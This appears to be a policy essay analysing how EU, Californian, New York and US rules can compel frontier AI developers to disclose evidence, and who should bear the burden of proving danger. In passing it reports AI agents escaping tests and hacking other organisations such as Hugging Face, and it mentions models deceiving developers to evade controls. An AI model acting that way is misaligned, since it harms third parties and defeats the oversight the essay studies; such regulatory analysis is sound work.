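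The maximum fine is large enough to deter some omissions even when detection is unlikely. Christoph calculates that 3% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. With a 10% chance of detection, a €9 billion fine would deter an omission worth up to €900 million to the company.

When written answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test the model itself or appoint independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request access to source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which helps keep the tests secret. These powers work best on a model that the Commission already knows about.

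The Commission can reopen a case if its decision to close it was based on incomplete information. A developer that wins leniency by withholding a record therefore cannot be sure that the leniency will last.

Christoph notes that the Commission promises more trust to companies that sign its voluntary code of practice, while non-signatories can expect more requests for information. This would give a developer with something to hide an extra reason to sign.

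### Reports to California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. New York's legislature later amended the RAISE Act to align it with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

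These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. In New York, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

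Neither law makes the developer prove that a model is safe before releasing it. The developer chooses most of the tests and describes the results, and the state would have to show that the developer broke the rules. A half-truth is punishable if it is "materially false or misleading" and concerns catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Large developers can also be punished for such statements about compliance with their own frameworks. Both laws exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

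A ban on misleading statements can also encourage silence. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raises the objection that companies may avoid talking about catastrophic risk, since anything they say could later count as misleading. The required reports limit this effect, but a company could still cut back on interviews, research papers and other voluntary statements.

New York law lets a developer remove trade secrets and security details from a published document, but the developer must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can then see that something is missing, which they must know before they can be skeptical about it, and an investigator may be able to obtain the original.

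The duty to report incidents is narrow in both California and New York. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of late changes to SB 53, legislators limited several categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. In New York, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody, so New York would probably have required a report only if the agents had deceived their developer in this way.

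In New York, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough facts to form a reasonable belief that it did. A developer therefore cannot gain time by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion, but it could still delay the deadline by leaving its logs unread and so not learning the facts.

The financial penalties are small. California's maximum is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the chance of detection is 10%, a $1 million fine deters only omissions worth less than $100,000 to the company, which is tiny compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. Damage to a company's reputation may be the stronger deterrent.

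Starting in January, a large developer must also file a statement with New York identifying its owners, offices and contacts. It may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without one. This gives the regulator a list of companies to question, but no information about their training runs.

### People who can report an omission

Employees are often the best source on what a company left out. SB 53 extends whistleblower protection, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, but a late amendment removed contractors from this protection, according to a California Legislature analysis. Contractors who prepare data or maintain a cluster may know about a run that does not appear in any report.

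New York's act contains no whistleblower protections, but the public can report safety incidents to the state. In Europe, companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Other people and organisations can use a separate complaint tool, described in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Business customers may notice that a model doesn't behave as documented, but they rarely know how the developer trained it.

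### Voluntary review and compulsory withdrawal

On 2 June 2026, the White House ordered the creation of a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains that developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before release, mainly so it can examine the models' hacking abilities and other national security risks. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Developers do not have to prove anything, and the order sets no penalty for declining to take part.

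The framework applies to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", according to a definition quoted by the Center for American Progress. A developer that wanted to avoid review could test its model half-heartedly and cite the poor results.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department banned foreign nationals, including foreign employees of American companies, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day, and the department lifted its restrictions at the end of June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

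The government did not rely on evidence that Anthropic chose to disclose. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic said the government believed it knew a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company called the method narrow and said the risks were no greater than those of models already on the market.

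Amazon played a role like the challenger's in Ben-Porath and Lipman's procedure, except that the export rules set no fine for a false accusation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision because it was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. The digital-rights group EFF objected that other models with similar hacking abilities faced only the voluntary review.

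The episode also changed views of the voluntary framework, which the Center for American Progress now calls "de facto licensing". Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that the White House maintains it neither approved nor disapproved one of OpenAI's releases. If developers fear that staying out will invite an export ban, most will probably take part, but the same fear gives them a reason to withhold their most worrying results.

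The table compares the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the developer must show | What silence can lead to | Are true but partial answers punishable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | That it has crossed 10^25 operations; answers to requests; grounds for any exemption | Designation by the Commission; a fine of up to 3% of turnover | Yes, if it answers a request incompletely through intent or negligence |
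| California's SB 53 | Its safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | A penalty of up to $1 million | If materially misleading, unless reasonable and in good faith |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus a statement of ownership | A penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million | If materially misleading, with the same exception, or if a required document is not compliant |
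| US voluntary framework | Nothing | No stated penalty, but possible action under other laws | The order requires no disclosure |

Federal agencies can also compel evidence under other powers. On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

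### Models used only inside the company

Many of these duties take effect when a model is released, so a developer can avoid them by keeping the model inside the company. In New York, for example, a developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to third parties, but giving outside evaluators access doesn't trigger this requirement.

California and New York partly fill this gap. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, which removes the risk of alerting competitors. But because the duty covers only "any assessment", the state learns little from a developer that carries out few. New York also requires each large developer to have a framework for managing internal risks and to follow it, so a developer that did no assessments could be violating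 its own framework.

EU law contains an exception for models that a company uses only for internal processes. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exception applies only if the processes are not essential to a product or service for others, people's rights are unaffected, and the model poses no systemic risk. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations would therefore normally not qualify. A separate exemption for research is harder to interpret, and it has become the main legal issue in the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic.

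### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, shortly after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other organisations during tests. Both companies volunteered documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Even if the voluntary documents were accurate, the companies had chosen which ones to provide.

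On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not announced any finding that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law.

The companies may have a strong legal defence. The AI Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to the wording quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024). Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". In Scannell's view, an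 agent that escapes from a test has not been put into service.

A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not police testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable when a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the interview, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

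The wording about research supports Scannell's position if a company has only tested a model and never offered it to anyone. The Commission's case is stronger if the company used that model, or a closely related one, in a product. The Act's early notification provision also fits poorly with the idea that developers have no duties before release, because developers must notify as soon as they know that a model will cross the threshold.

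The outcome will affect what evidence the Commission can demand. The Commission may request information it needs to check whether a provider is complying with the Act. If the Act does not cover a research model, the developer can argue that the Commission has no right to that model's training records. The Commission would then have to find out whether research was the model's only purpose, and the developer would hold most of that evidence too.

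### Which decisions work when developers withhold evidence

The laws and proposals involve six kinds of decision. The table shows which of them still work if a developer may withhold true records.

| Decision | Proof needed | Does it work with selective disclosure? | Extra source that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply duties above a compute threshold | Proof that the total is below the threshold | Yes, if duties are the default and small developers can prove their size; no, if duties depend on admission | Chip registries, cloud records and compute accounting |
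| Allow release after proof | Proof that the model meets a defined standard | Yes, though some safe models will lack proof | Tests run by the regulator on committed weights |
| Punish reported incidents | Proof that an incident occurred | No, because developers gain by not reporting | Victims, employees and compulsory searches of logs |
| Order and confirm a pause | Proof that no prohibited training took place | The order can work; confirmation fails without complete accounts | Inspectors and monitoring from the first day |
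| Ban certain training data | Proof that the data were absent | Only if the developer must supply a complete transcript for each model | Replay of the transcript, suppliers and data workers |
| Stop a run as dangerous | Proof of danger, or the lack of a required proof of safety | No, if the regulator depends on the developer for proof of danger | Independent tests, employees and other informed companies |

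The answers follow from the rule that a regulator must treat a developer at least as leniently as any other developer whose evidence the first could match. None of the laws described here requires proof of safety before release, although the voluntary American review could develop into such a requirement.

A ban on release is much easier to check than a pause in training. When Anthropic suspended its two models in June, any customer could confirm it by trying to use them. Nobody outside a company can check an internal training run this way, and power readings cannot yet rule out a large amount of hidden computing. The EU's powers also mainly concern the market. Christoph explains that the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It is less certain whether the Commission could order a developer to stop training.

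A developer could also get around a ban on certain training data by training one model on a banned document and using that model to write synthetic data for a second. The second model's training transcript could still correctly show that the document was absent.

### Who should have to prove danger

The last decision in the table, stopping a dangerous run or release, depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main proposal already before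 Congress.

There are good reasons to make the government prove its claim. The export ban in June relied on disputed technical evidence and disrupted a product with hundreds of millions of users. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the government's letter "standardless" and noted that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting. A judge could require the government to present its evidence and let the company respond, which would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked or favour a competitor.

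Developers also cannot prove that a model has no dangerous abilities. If the law demanded such proof, it would in effect ban every new model, including safe ones. A company may also be more willing to share worrying results in confidence if it knows officials cannot shut down its product on suspicion alone.

The main argument against this burden is that the developer holds most of the evidence. It can withhold a test result that shows danger, or never run the test, and the government will then have little to show a court. Some dangers also become imminent only after release, when it may be too late to recover copies of the weights. If developers can choose among unlicensed evaluators, they may submit only the most favourable report.

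An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that outside evidence lets the government prove this for ten of them. If the government has the burden of proof, it blocks those ten and the other 40 reach the market. Suppose instead that developers must pass a test, which 80% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones pass. Then five dangerous models reach the market, but the rule blocks 190 safe ones.

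The test prevents 35 more dangerous releases but adds 190 mistaken refusals. It is the better rule if one dangerous release does more harm than about 5.4 mistaken refusals. If only five models in 1,000 were dangerous, that threshold would rise to about 57. People who value safety equally can therefore disagree about the burden of proof if they disagree about how common dangerous models are.

If a developer could hire three independent evaluators and submit only the best report, a dangerous model's chance of passing would rise from 10% to about 27%. The regulator could prevent this by choosing the evaluator itself or requiring the developer to submit every report.

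The law could also divide the burden of proof. The government would first have to present credible evidence of danger from a source other than the developer, such as an employee or an independent test. The developer would then have to answer with complete records, and the court could assume the worst about any it refused to produce. EU law already allows something close to the first step. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding, meaning one based on evidence that is sufficient unless the company rebuts it.

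Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a lower standard in June, in an essay quoted by Rozenshtein. He wrote that the government should be able to block models that third-party assessment found "to present unacceptable risks", with protection against arbitrary decisions. An unacceptable risk does not have to be imminent, so a court could act on this standard while the evidence was incomplete. The court would then need a rule for how much the missing records should count against the developer.
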